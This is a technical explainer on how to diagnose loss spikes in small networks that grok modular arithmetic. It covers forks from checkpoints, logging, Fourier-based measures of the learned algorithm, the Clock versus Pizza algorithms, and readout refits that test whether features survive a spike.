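The best way to identify the cause of a spike is to start several new runs, or forks, from a checkpoint saved before it, each with one change. In the table, the predictions for rounding and for weight decay with normalisation are based largely on the experiments above, and the others follow from the mechanisms.

| Change in the fork | Spike from rounding | Spike from Adam's instability | Spike from weight decay with normalisation |
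|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the loss in float64 | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Subtract the average logit gradient | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Switch off weight decay before normalisation layers | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Raise ε to 10⁻⁵ | Disappears | Probably disappears | Uninformative |

The most useful single test is to compute the loss in float64, which separates rounding from the other causes and takes a one-line change. Lowering the learning rate, a common remedy for unstable training, is less helpful for diagnosis, since Liu and colleagues found that smaller learning rates made slingshots more likely.

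The fork has to start well before the spike, preferably before many examples reach a loss of exactly zero. Switching to float64 after that point restores the missing gradients while Adam's √v is still tiny, which might itself cause a jump. The researcher also needs some unchanged forks, because if the spike doesn't recur in those, its absence from a changed fork is not evidence about its cause.

Weight decay doesn't rule out rounding either. Liu and colleagues argue that it usually keeps the right answer's lead below 16. But Nanda and colleagues trained their main network with strong weight decay, and it still reached a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, only about twice the gap between 1 and the next float32 number. It is therefore safer to measure how many examples have collapsed than to assume none have.

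### What to record

Thilak and colleagues recorded six quantities, which make a good core for a log. They are training loss and accuracy, held-out loss and accuracy, the norm of the last layer, and the relative change in each layer's features from one step to the next. To identify the cause of a spike, the log also needs:

- the share of training examples whose loss is exactly zero in the precision used for training
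- the lengths of the average readout row w and the average feature vector h, and the cosine of the angle between them, which approaches −1 before a slingshot
- the typical size of Adam's updates and of √v
- the norm of each group of weights that feeds a normalisation layer, if there is one.

Counting exact zeros is better than counting leads above 16. With many wrong answers, the lead at which the loss rounds to zero can depend on the order in which the software adds the terms. If it adds the terms for 112 equal wrong answers before adding the 1, the right answer has to lead by nearly 21. For the same reason, the software version and the loss function belong in the record. Prieto and colleagues found that their own simple version of one PyTorch function let networks keep learning after the loss had reached exactly zero.

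All of these values should be logged at every step and computed from the same weights. Many training programs compute the training loss before the update and the held-out loss after it. This usually matters little, but at a slingshot a single update can change the weights enough to take a network from near-perfect accuracy to chance. It also helps to log a float64 version of each loss, because float32 calculations can't distinguish a loss of 10⁻⁸ from zero.

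Checkpoints take more space, but saving a small network at every step is feasible. A one-layer transformer like Nanda and colleagues' has roughly 226,000 weights. With Adam's two running averages, each checkpoint takes about 2.7 megabytes, or around 108 gigabytes for a run of 40,000 steps. A rolling buffer needs far less space. The program keeps the last 200 steps in memory, about 540 megabytes, and writes them to disk as soon as training loss passes the spike threshold. It then saves every step until the loss returns to its earlier level, and gradually spaces the checkpoints out. A fall in held-out accuracy should trigger the same procedure, because accuracy can collapse late in training without affecting the training loss.

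A checkpoint without Adam's running averages is a poor starting point for a fork. If Adam restarts with empty averages, its bias correction makes the first update almost as large as the learning rate for every weight whose gradient is well above ε. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is more than twice the size of the updates in Liu and colleagues' slingshot. The restart could cause damage that the researcher then blames on the original spike.

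The record should also include the random seed, the split between training and held-out examples, the batch order and the type of hardware, but even these may not be enough to reproduce a run. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of training runs, two runs on addition modulo 113 had the same settings, seed and data split. One learned four frequencies and finished with perfect held-out accuracy, while the other learned five and finished at 99.84%. 575-lab attributes the difference to graphics processors adding numbers in a varying order, which produces tiny rounding differences that grew over 40,000 steps. A stored network state is therefore more reliable than a seed, and running several unchanged forks from that state shows how much of a difference between forks is due to chance.

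Several independent seeds are also needed, because one network's response to a spike may not be typical. Spikes come at different steps in different runs, so averaging the loss curves step by step would flatten the spikes. Lining up the runs at the peak of each spike and showing the individual curves is better.

### What checkpoints 100 epochs apart miss

575-lab's collection contains two complete runs of a one-layer transformer, one on addition modulo 53 and one on addition modulo 113. The logs record loss and accuracy for every epoch, and each epoch is a single update on the whole training set. There is a checkpoint every 100 epochs, for a total of 200 in the modulo 53 run and 400 in the modulo 113 run. The networks have no normalisation layers, so the mechanism that Li and colleagues describe is ruled out.

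This spacing works well for slow changes. In the larger run, held-out accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. The embedding had a clean circle for frequency 34 by epoch 4,100, and the circles for frequencies 21, 44 and 26 followed at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300. The checkpoints also show the network dropping frequency 6, which accounted for 2.8% of the embedding's variance at epoch 9,000 and only 0.1% by epoch 15,000.

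A short spike could fall entirely between two checkpoints. If the loss is high for ten epochs, the chance that any checkpoint falls within them is one in ten. The chance that a checkpoint captures the state right after one particular update is one in a hundred. A plot of the logged loss would still show the spike, unless it included only every hundredth value, but the weights from that period would not have been saved.

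Suppose such a spike happened at epoch 20,050, and the checkpoints at epochs 20,000 and 20,100 contained the same four frequencies at the same strengths. You couldn't tell from those checkpoints whether the rule stayed in the network throughout, or the spike damaged it and the next 50 updates repaired it. Rerunning those 100 epochs from the earlier checkpoint and saving every step could show which happened, but only if the checkpoint includes Adam's averages and the spike happens again. 575-lab's instructions cover loading the network for analysis, so anyone who wants to resume training from these checkpoints would first need to check whether the files contain the optimiser's state.

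## Measuring the learned algorithm at each checkpoint

A researcher who knows which algorithm the network learned can look for its parts directly in checkpoints from before, during and after a loss spike. In modular addition, this means looking for a few waves in the weights and logits. Nanda and colleagues designed the standard measures to track a network's progress towards grokking, but these measures work equally well for tracking the algorithm afterwards.

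### Finding the key frequencies

Any list of p numbers is the sum of a constant and cosine and sine waves at (p − 1)/2 frequencies, which makes 56 frequencies when p = 113. To find out which of them a network uses:

1. Take the embedding, which holds one vector E(a) for each number a. For each frequency k, compute (2/p) Σ_a E(a)cos(w_k a) and (2/p) Σ_a E(a)sin(w_k a), and note the lengths of these two vectors.
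2. Multiply the readout by the output weights of the middle layer. The product is the neuron-logit map, with one row for each answer and one column for each neuron. Transform it in the same way, with the answer c in place of a.
3. Take as key frequencies those whose vectors in the neuron-logit map are clearly longer than the rest.
4. Delete each of these frequencies from the logits in turn (an ablation) and confirm that the loss rises.

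The third step uses the neuron-logit map because an embedding can contain frequencies that the network hardly uses. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main network had six noticeable frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. One network in *The Clock and the Pizza* had six circles in its embedding, and three of them gave an accuracy of only 16.7% on their own.

In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the five key frequencies reproduced the neuron-logit map with an error below 0.55% of its norm. When the researchers removed the directions corresponding to those frequencies from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing.

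### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Write z_c(a,b) for the logit of answer c on the pair (a,b), and K for the set of key frequencies. The part of the logits that belongs to the Fourier algorithm is:

C_k(c) = (2/p²) Σ z_c(a,b)cos(w_k(a+b))
S_k(c) = (2/p²) Σ z_c(a,b)sin(w_k(a+b))
y_c(a,b) = Σ_k [C_k(c)cos(w_k(a+b)) + S_k(c)sin(w_k(a+b))]

The first two sums run over all p² pairs and the third over the frequencies in K. If m_c is the average logit of answer c over all pairs, then:

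restricted logits = m_c + y_c(a,b)
excluded logits = z_c(a,b) − y_c(a,b)

Restricted loss and excluded loss are the cross-entropy losses of these two sets of logits. (Nanda and colleagues work with all four products of a wave in a and a wave in b at each key frequency, 20 terms in total. Those products also cover waves in a − b, which the formulas above leave out.)

Each measure belongs with particular examples:

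| Measure | Compute it on | After grokking | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | Held-out pairs | Low | High |
| Excluded loss | Training pairs | High | Low if the network has memorised them |
| Gini coefficient | Weights only | Usually high | Usually lower |

Held-out pairs suit restricted loss, which tests whether the key frequencies alone give right answers to unseen sums. Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on training pairs to separate the rule from memorisation. They expect a memorising solution to spread thinly over all the frequencies, so it should still fit its training pairs after the five key ones are removed, while a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm can't. On held-out pairs, excluded loss would be high for both.

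The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, measures how unevenly the wave lengths are distributed. Sort the N lengths from smallest to largest, x₁ to x_N:

G = Σ_i (2i − N − 1)x_i / (N Σ_i x_i)

G is 0 if all the lengths are equal and 1 − 1/N if only one is above zero. If five of 56 lengths are equal and the other 51 are zero, G is 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Doubling every weight leaves G unchanged, and G can be computed without first choosing key frequencies.

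In 21 networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay in various set-ups, the Gini coefficient of the neuron-logit map ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. In three networks they trained with dropout instead, which switches off half the neurons at random at each step, it was only 0.49 to 0.56, although held-out accuracy was above 99.95%. A low Gini coefficient is therefore poor evidence that a rule is missing. A high coefficient doesn't show which frequencies a network uses, so it could stay the same even if all of them were replaced.

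### The rule forms while held-out loss is high

Nanda and colleagues call the three phases of their main run memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. (A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out a computation.)

| Measure | Memorisation, epochs 0–1,400 | Circuit formation, epochs 1,400–9,400 | Cleanup, epochs 9,400–14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
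| Held-out loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Gini coefficient | Changes little | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

Excluded loss rose during circuit formation because the network came to depend on the key frequencies for answers it had previously memorised. Held-out loss stayed high because the memorised part was still adding large, wrong contributions to the logits of unseen pairs. Keeping only the key frequencies removed those contributions, and held-out accuracy measured this way improved before the full network's did. A network can therefore contain much of the rule while its held-out loss is still high.

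The pattern held in four more networks with other random seeds. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Removing the key frequencies from the finished networks raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence for latent structure before grokking, but it doesn't show what happens during a loss spike, which could hide or destroy the rule in some other way.

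Restricted loss alone would be weaker evidence, because memorised answers can lower it. For example, a network with p = 113 could memorise the training pairs, 30% of the table, by giving the right answer a logit of 20 on each of them, with every other logit zero, including all those on held-out pairs. But C_k and S_k are averages over the whole table, so they include the right answers memorised for the training pairs. With five key frequencies, the restricted logit of the right answer on a held-out pair is about 5 × 2 × 0.3 × 20/113, or 0.53, above the average logit. Restricted loss is then about 4.21, below the 4.73 of uniform guessing. With Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies, the right answer would almost always have the highest restricted logit, so restricted accuracy would be close to 100% for a network that had only memorised.

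The leak can't explain the rise in excluded loss in Nanda and colleagues' runs. In the imaginary network, removing the key frequencies lowers the right logit on training pairs from 20 to about 19.5, which barely affects the loss. It's still safer to estimate the waves from held-out pairs alone, by fitting a constant and the key waves to z_c(a,b) by least squares for each answer c. With this method, the imaginary network's estimated waves are exactly zero.

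### Following the rule through a spike

An experimenter can track the original solution by choosing its key frequencies from a checkpoint well before the spike, before looking at the spike itself, and keeping them fixed. Picking the strongest frequencies afresh at every checkpoint will always yield some, so the experimenter may mistake a new solution for the old one. After the loss recovers, the experimenter can choose the frequencies again without reference to the old set and compare the two sets.

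Finding the same five frequencies at similar strengths in both sets suggests retention. Two random choices of five frequencies out of 56 would match completely about once in 3.8 million cases. But they would share at least one frequency 38.5% of the time, so a single match is weak evidence of retention. Two of Nanda and colleagues' four other seeds happen to share one frequency with the main network, frequency 42 for one seed and 52 for the other.

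Even complete agreement doesn't prove that the rule worked throughout the spike, because circles that survive in the embedding could lead the network to relearn the rule with its old frequencies.

A second difficulty is that a spike can greatly change the size of the logits without changing their pattern. Chryseis Liu (2026), in *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition*, ran into this problem with a network of 512 neurons that learned addition modulo 23. In a neuron that does its part of the Fourier algorithm well, the phase of the output wave (how far it is shifted) is twice that of the input wave. Liu scored each neuron on how closely it followed this relation and added up the scores, giving neurons with larger weights more influence. The total peaked at epoch 9,400 and then fell, although held-out accuracy was still rising and did not reach 95% until epoch 10,400.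 When Liu divided the total by the total weighting, the score was near its maximum well before grokking and showed no such fall.

The undivided score depends on the size of the weights as well as their structure. Doubling all the weights multiplies it by 16 but leaves the divided score unchanged. The overall norm of the weights correlated more strongly with held-out accuracy (0.94) than the undivided score did (0.85), so a high correlation doesn't prove that a score measures the algorithm. The main analysis covers only one run, but the scaling problem follows from arithmetic and applies to any network.

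Liu found another source of error in the way the program stored the weights. Reading them in two different coordinate systems gave undivided scores that were almost exact opposites (correlation −0.99). The whole procedure is therefore worth testing on a network with hand-written cosine weights before it is applied to a loss spike.

Restricted loss needs two adjustments to separate size from structure. The first is to leave out the constant m_c. In the earlier p = 7 example, the constant includes the 5 added to one logit, so ordinary restricted loss is 2.39, as high as the network's loss. Without the constant, it is 0.53, the same as before the disturbance.

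The second adjustment rescales the remaining logits by whichever factor gives the lowest loss on training pairs, from zero up to the factor that restores their pre-spike size. If the waves have only shrunk, the adjusted loss on held-out pairs returns to about its old value. If they no longer carry information about the answer, the best factor is close to zero and the loss is about ln p. The results should include the factor, because a large one means the conclusion rests on a weak signal. Rescaling would also magnify any leak from memorised pairs, which is another reason to estimate the waves from held-out pairs only.

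Excluded loss is hard to interpret at the peak, when the ordinary training loss is already high. The difference between excluded loss and training loss is more useful, because it measures how much the key frequencies still contribute to the model's answers on the training data.

The table below contains invented numbers for a network with p = 113 and key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In all four cases, held-out loss rises from 0.01 to 5.20 and returns to 0.01. Each cell gives the values before the spike, at its peak and after recovery. Restricted loss includes both adjustments. "New set" means the frequencies chosen again after recovery and also applied to the earlier checkpoints.

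| Invented example | New set | Restricted loss, old set | Restricted loss, new set | Rise in training loss on removing old set | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained but not expressed | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 6.5 / 6.1 / 6.5 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Partly damaged | 14, 35, 41, 52 | 0.01 / 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.90 / 0.01 | 6.5 / 2.4 / 5.8 | 0.85 / 0.71 / 0.84 |
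| Lost and relearned | 9, 23, 30, 50 | 0.01 / 4.73 / 4.73 | 4.73 / 4.73 / 0.01 | 6.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.85 |
| Replaced | 9, 23, 30, 50 | 0.01 / 2.60 / 4.73 | 4.73 / 1.10 / 0.01 | 6.5 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 0.85 / 0.70 / 0.85 |

The last two rows have the same values before the spike and after recovery, and differ only at the peak. In the replaced case, the new frequencies already support many right answers while the old ones are fading. In the lost case, neither set works at the peak, and the new one appears only during recovery. Real spikes will often be less clear-cut, and the noise baseline determines how far a value must be from chance to count.

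A high restricted loss at the peak doesn't rule out retention, because all these logit measures depend on the readout, and the spike could have scrambled the readout while leaving the waves in the neurons. One check is to take the combinations of neurons that carried cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) in the pre-spike neuron-logit map and test whether they still carry those waves at the peak. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, a single wave explained 93 to 98% of the variance in each combination. If the fit stays that good during the spike, the middle layers are still computing the sum. If it falls, the neurons may have changed roles, and only refitting the readout can show whether the information is still available.

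These measures can also be used without starting from the old frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the highest value. This would detect a network's dependence on a frequency that nobody had thought to check, and the individual values show which frequency it is.

### A switch between the Clock and the Pizza

A network could keep its frequencies and still change what it does with them. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b. The Pizza algorithm starts from the same two points on the circle but takes the point midway between them. At frequency k, the two algorithms produce these logits:

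Clock: cos(w_k(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre identifies the sum, but is harder to read when the midpoint is close to the centre. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair whose midpoint is near the centre of one circle can have a midpoint farther from the centre of another. However, it doesn't have to multiply waves. It can use |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t, and neurons that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero can compute the absolute values.

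Restricted and excluded loss suit the Clock better than the Pizza. In a pure Pizza network, the waves in a + b have 2/π (about 64%) of their full height, because that is the average of the extra factor. If a network switched from Clock to Pizza during a spike, with the same frequencies and wave heights, its restricted logits would shrink by about a third. Excluded loss would also be misleading, because at a single frequency, removing the average wave leaves a contribution in favour of the right answer on the 56% of pairs for which the factor exceeds 64%. Some of the rule would therefore survive the exclusion and look like memorisation. A researcher could easily mistake the switch for partial damage.

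*The Clock and the Pizza* introduces two measures that separate the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value near 1 rules out the Clock. The second is called distance irrelevance:

q = (average over d of the spread of right-answer logits among pairs with a − b = d) / (spread of right-answer logits over all pairs)

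Here "spread" means standard deviation. In a Pizza network, the difference between a and b largely determines the right answer's logit, so q is typically below 0.4. In a Clock network, q is typically above 0.4. With p = 59, a transformer with constant attention had a q of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 99%, while one with ordinary attention had a q of 0.85 and a gradient symmetricity of 33%. Fitting both logit formulas directly also helps. For single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

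Both measures need little enough computation to use at every checkpoint near a spike. Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended on its width and on how much of its attention mechanism was active, and the transition between them was sharp. A spike that disrupted attention might therefore push a network from one algorithm to the other. This is speculative because the comparison was between separately trained networks, not stages of one run.

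Some solutions fit neither description. Among the one-layer transformers in *The Clock and the Pizza* that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12%. A network can fail the test and still have periodic structure, because the test examines the main directions of variation in the embedding, and one direction can mix two frequencies of similar strength. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. But a researcher should still confirm before the spike that the chosen measures describe the network well, because if they already fit poorly, a poor fit at the peak is not evidence of damage.

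### Choosing the basis for other operations

Waves in a and b suit addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding angles. Multiplication modulo a prime needs a different order. For every prime p there is a number g, called a generator, whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
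| Fastest wave | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, modulo p − 1. For example, with p = 7 and generator 3, the numbers 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3. Their product is 12, which leaves 5, and the exponent of 5 is 2 + 3 = 5. Because multiplication becomes addition of exponents, a network can solve it with the same Fourier algorithm. The researcher sets aside pairs that contain 0, replaces a, b and c by their exponents and p by p − 1, and then follows the usual procedure. For division, the exponents are subtracted. A different generator would renumber the frequencies, so the researcher must use the same one at every checkpoint.

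Even a perfect solution looks like noise when its values are in the wrong order. The bottom row of the table is a single wave in the exponent. When the numbers are sorted by ordinary size, from 1 to 6, its values become +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1. The ordinary Fourier transform of these values has the same strength, √7, at each of the three frequencies, so its Gini coefficient is 0. For every prime, a network that uses a single frequency in the exponent spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies.

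Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found this kind of even spread when they trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. In the ordinary basis, networks that had grokked addition used a few frequencies, while those that had grokked multiplication used all of them about equally, with stronger cosines than sines. Their Fourier Frequency Density, roughly the share of frequencies at least half as strong as the strongest, fell as networks grokked addition but stayed at 1.0 for multiplication. Their Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the weaker of the cosine and sine parts by the stronger at each frequency and averages the results. It stayed high for addition and fell for multiplication. Frequency density alone would therefore have shown no sign of the multiplication rule,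 even after grokking.

Furuta and colleagues did not try to work out the full multiplication algorithm, so the even spread doesn't prove that their networks used discrete logarithms, but their transfer experiments fit that idea. They froze the middle layers of a grokked network and trained a new embedding and readout around them for a different operation. When training data were scarce, middle layers from addition sped up learning of multiplication, and vice versa. Frozen embeddings didn't transfer between the two. Both results would be expected if the operations used similar computations on differently ordered numbers. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because middle layers from a subtraction network failed to transfer even to subtraction.

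The right basis can also differ between a network's embedding and its output. For a² + b², Furuta and colleagues found that the embedding resembled the one for multiplication, while the neuron-logit map had a few strong frequencies, as in addition. A simple explanation is that the network places a² on the circle and then adds as usual. As a function of a, a wave in a² spreads over all the ordinary frequencies, and it contains only cosines because a and −a have the same square. The embedding would then need a Fourier transform in a², while the ordinary transform would still work for the output. For ab + a + b, which equals (a+1)(b+1) − 1, the natural choice is to add one to every number and then use discrete logarithms.

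This matters for spikes because much of the best evidence on slingshots comes from modular division, including Thilak and colleagues' main example. The number 5 is a suitable generator for division modulo 97. An analysis in the ordinary basis could miss the rule at every checkpoint, and a researcher might then conclude that the spike had destroyed it. One safeguard is to confirm that restricted loss is low at a checkpoint with high held-out accuracy before interpreting any value from the spike. Some tasks may have no basis that passes this check. Furuta and colleagues found no clear Fourier pattern for harder polynomials such as a² + ab + b², so tests of survival there can't depend on knowing the algorithm.

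## Testing whether the features can still be used or quickly restored

For a task such as a² + ab + b², which has no clear Fourier pattern, researchers can't look for the parts of a known algorithm. They can still test whether the network's features support correct answers on unseen pairs, and whether a small repair or a little training restores those answers. These tests are also useful for modular addition, because they can succeed even when a spike has scrambled the readout or the network has changed its algorithm.

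### Refitting the readout

A refit has five steps:

1. Freeze every layer below the readout.
2. Run all the training pairs through the frozen layers. Put the resulting feature vectors h(a,b) into a matrix H, with one row for each pair.
3. Write a target row for each pair, with 1 − 1/p for the right answer and −1/p for every other answer. These rows form the matrix T.
4. Find the readout B that minimises ‖HB − T‖² + τ‖B‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The solution is B = (HᵀH + τI)⁻¹HᵀT.
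5. For each held-out pair, compute h(a,b)B and take the answer with the largest value. The share of right answers is the refit's held-out accuracy.

This is ridge regression, and τ sets the penalty on B's large weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan set τ to 0.001 times the number of training pairs.

The fit must exclude the held-out pairs, because a readout with enough features can memorise them. The networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained on addition modulo 31 had 512 features, with 193 pairs held out. If the feature vectors of those pairs are linearly independent, which is almost certain even if the features are random numbers, some readout gets all 193 right, so a perfect score would not be evidence of a rule. Choosing τ or the layer by held-out accuracy also leaks information about the held-out pairs, but less.

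Some held-out pairs are also too easy. Since a + b = b + a, a network that has memorised the answer to (3, 5) may give the same answer to (5, 3). When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers had just fitted their training set, they were typically right on 28% of the held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, but on only 0.06% of the others. A memorising network could therefore appear to have learned part of the rule. It is safer to score a refit only on held-out pairs whose mirror images are held out too.

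The effect of τ also depends on the size of the features. If all of them shrink to a tenth, HᵀH shrinks to a hundredth, so the same τ acts as a penalty a hundred times stronger. A slingshot creates another problem by adding a growing common vector to the features. One remedy is to subtract the average training features first and set τ in proportion to the remaining variation. A researcher can test these choices on a checkpoint from before the spike, where the refit should do about as well as the network, and then keep them fixed.

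If a refit succeeds at the peak of a spike, a linear readout fitted only to training pairs can still use the frozen features to classify unseen pairs by their sum. This doesn't show that the network learned those features, so it is essential to run the same refit on a network that never learned the rule.

### Refits during learning, and the Fourier fraction

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether a network can keep improving its features while its training loss stays flat at a positive value. They trained 20 networks with p = 31, each on a random 80% of the table, and decided in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000.

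In that period, every network classified all its training pairs correctly throughout. Training loss stayed close to 1.5 (uniform guessing gives 3.43) and varied by less than 8%, but held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. By update 6,000, the refit's held-out accuracy was already above 70% in every run, while no network's own held-out accuracy exceeded 5.7%.

They also measured how much of the features' variation depends only on the sum, which they call the Fourier fraction. Let h_m(a,b) be the activity of neuron m, h̄_m(s) its average over the p pairs whose sum is s, and μ_m its average over all p² pairs. Then:

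A = p Σ_m Σ_s (h̄_m(s) − μ_m)² / Σ_m Σ_(a,b) (h_m(a,b) − μ_m)²

A is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum and 0 if averaging over pairs with the same sum removes all the variation. It covers all frequencies, so there is no need to choose key ones. Multiplying all the features by a constant or adding a constant to each neuron doesn't change A, which makes it convenient during a slingshot.

In the 20 networks, A rose from about 0.02 to about 0.115 during the flat period, mostly because its denominator, the total variation, shrank to about a fifth of its earlier value. The numerator, the part that depends on the sum, grew by only 22 to 31%. Reporting both parts is more informative than reporting the ratio alone, since A could fall in a spike either because the rule's signal shrank or because noise grew while the signal stayed intact.

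No value of A marks a working rule. Even an ideal network of one well-studied type, with one hidden layer and squared activations, reaches only 0.4, because squaring the sum of two waves also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. A memorising network can also have a high A. For example, a network could have one neuron for each answer, active only on the training pairs with that answer. If the training set is 80% of the table with p = 31, evenly spread over the sums, A is about 0.79, although every feature is zero on held-out pairs. A refit would reveal this, because it could not predict the answers to those pairs from features that are all zero. The Fourier fraction is best used alongside the refit, as a description of the features.

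Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found similar behaviour in deeper networks. They trained networks with three or four hidden layers on 50% to 80% of the table for p = 47 and 61, in 16 combinations of settings. In every combination, the refit reached 50% held-out accuracy before the network did, with a median lead of 1,200 to 9,500 updates.

### When the refit lags behind the network

The ordinary refit lagged behind the one-block transformer in all ten runs on addition modulo 113, even though the Fourier fraction at the input to the readout rose by about 0.8 and held-out accuracy ended at 99.9% or higher.

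This happens because each target row, with one high value and 112 low ones, is an equal sum of waves at all 56 frequencies, so the ridge readout has to fit every one of them. When the transformer's held-out accuracy reached 50%, its features carried only 7 to 13 of those frequencies in a form that worked on unseen pairs. At the rest, the readout fitted memorised patterns. In one run that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan repeated for closer analysis, the readout's predictions at frequencies outside the strongest eight explained 38% of the variance in their targets on training pairs, but were worse than a constant on held-out pairs. This explains why the refit overtook the network once it used only the eight frequencies strongest on the training data.

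The same filter slightly hurts networks that use every frequency. In one of the p = 31 networks, it cut the refit's lead from 2,800 updates to 2,400. For transformers with p = 61, eight frequencies were too few, and the filtered refit levelled off near 96%. Sixteen worked better, but the researchers chose that number after seeing the results.

They also tried a linear readout that minimises cross-entropy, like the network's own, and it closely tracked the transformer, with median leads of only 20 to 190 updates. For a task without a known set of frequencies, it is sensible to use this readout alongside ridge regression, because a failed ridge refit at the peak of a spike may just mean that memorised patterns have drowned out a few working frequencies.

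The two-block transformer comes closest to forgetting in this study, because it began to make training errors after it had generalised. At the worst point, it got between 45 and 438 of its 2,553 training pairs wrong. The filtered refit gained between 64 and 98 percentage points over a period that included both the rise in held-out accuracy and the later errors, so the gain doesn't show whether the features were still usable once the errors began.

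The study is good evidence that usable features can exist before they show in a network's answers, but weaker evidence about spikes. Its networks were mostly learning the rule for the first time, on small tasks. Its unusual optimiser moved the hidden weights by a fixed distance at every update, however small the gradient, and equally along every direction in which the gradient acted. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced this with a fixed-length step along the ordinary gradient, 20 three-layer networks generalised, but their training loss kept falling while they did. Adam could distort the features during a spike in ways that did not occur in this study.

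### Refits after forgetting and after memorising

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, provides evidence about forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) measured how far a refitted readout's accuracy on an old task fell after the network trained on new ones. The study refitted the readout because merely reordering the features would ruin the original readout without removing any information.

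In one experiment, an image classifier learned ten tasks of ten classes each. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% at the start to 20.8% after the tenth task, but a refit still reached 64.8%. In another experiment, with only two tasks, accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while the refit's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. A common measure of feature similarity, on which 1 means the same up to rotation and scaling, had dropped to 0.22 in the last block. The features had changed greatly by that measure but remained nearly as useful for the first task.

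A high score after forgetting still needs a baseline for comparison. In the two-task network, a refit to the first block alone reached 63.5% before the second task, so part of the final 80.1% may not depend on what the later layers learned. Also, unlike sums, nearby images tend to belong to the same class, so fairly crude features can have some success.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that had memorised images with partly random labels. They described each class by the main directions of variation in one layer's outputs, then assigned each new image to the class whose directions made the smallest angle with the image's output at that layer. With one exception, every network had at least one layer where this method was significantly more accurate than the network itself. For a convolutional network trained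 on pictures of clothing, the method's accuracy was up to 189% higher, or nearly three times the network's own.

That result used the same corrupted labels that the network was trained on. When Ketha and Ramaswamy used the true labels to define the classes, the largest gain for another architecture rose from 65% to 338%. The network had not changed, so the extra accuracy came from the true labels. A refit of a network that memorised wrong answers should therefore use those wrong answers. Using the right ones tests how useful the features are for learning the rule, which is a weaker claim than retention.

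### Forks from the peak of a spike

A refit changes only the readout. To test whether the whole network can recover, a researcher can start two training runs from the checkpoint with the highest loss, one that keeps Adam's running averages and one that resets them. If both recover equally fast, the speed comes from the weights, not from information stored in the averages. If only the first recovers, the weights alone are not enough under those settings, but they may still contain the rule. Large values of √v after a spike keep Adam's steps small, and the reset may have prevented recovery by removing that limit.

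A reset can also do damage because its first update is too large. Raising the learning rate gradually from near zero works better than letting the averages build up before moving the weights. The increase should last at least as many steps as Adam's average of squared gradients covers, which is around 50 for β₂ = 0.98 and 1,000 for β₂ = 0.999. Letting the averages build up doesn't help when every step uses the whole training set, because the gradient stays the same and m/√v still comes out at about 1 or −1 for each weight. Every comparison network needs the same learning-rate schedule.

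Kumar and Sankaranarayanan ran something close to a fork test on their two-block transformer. At update 12,000, after the model had generalised but before its training errors returned, they changed one setting and continued training.

| Change at update 12,000 | Runs | First training errors afterwards | Most training pairs wrong at once | Final held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17,800–22,000 | 45–438 | 94.1–99.4% |
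| Stop shrinking the logits | 3 | 18,800–19,700 | 57–217 | 98.3–99.7% |
| Cut the readout's step to a third | 3 | 21,600–23,000 | 59–395 | 95.0–97.0% |
| Cut the step for all other weight matrices to 30% | 3 | None | 0 | 98.6–99.7% |

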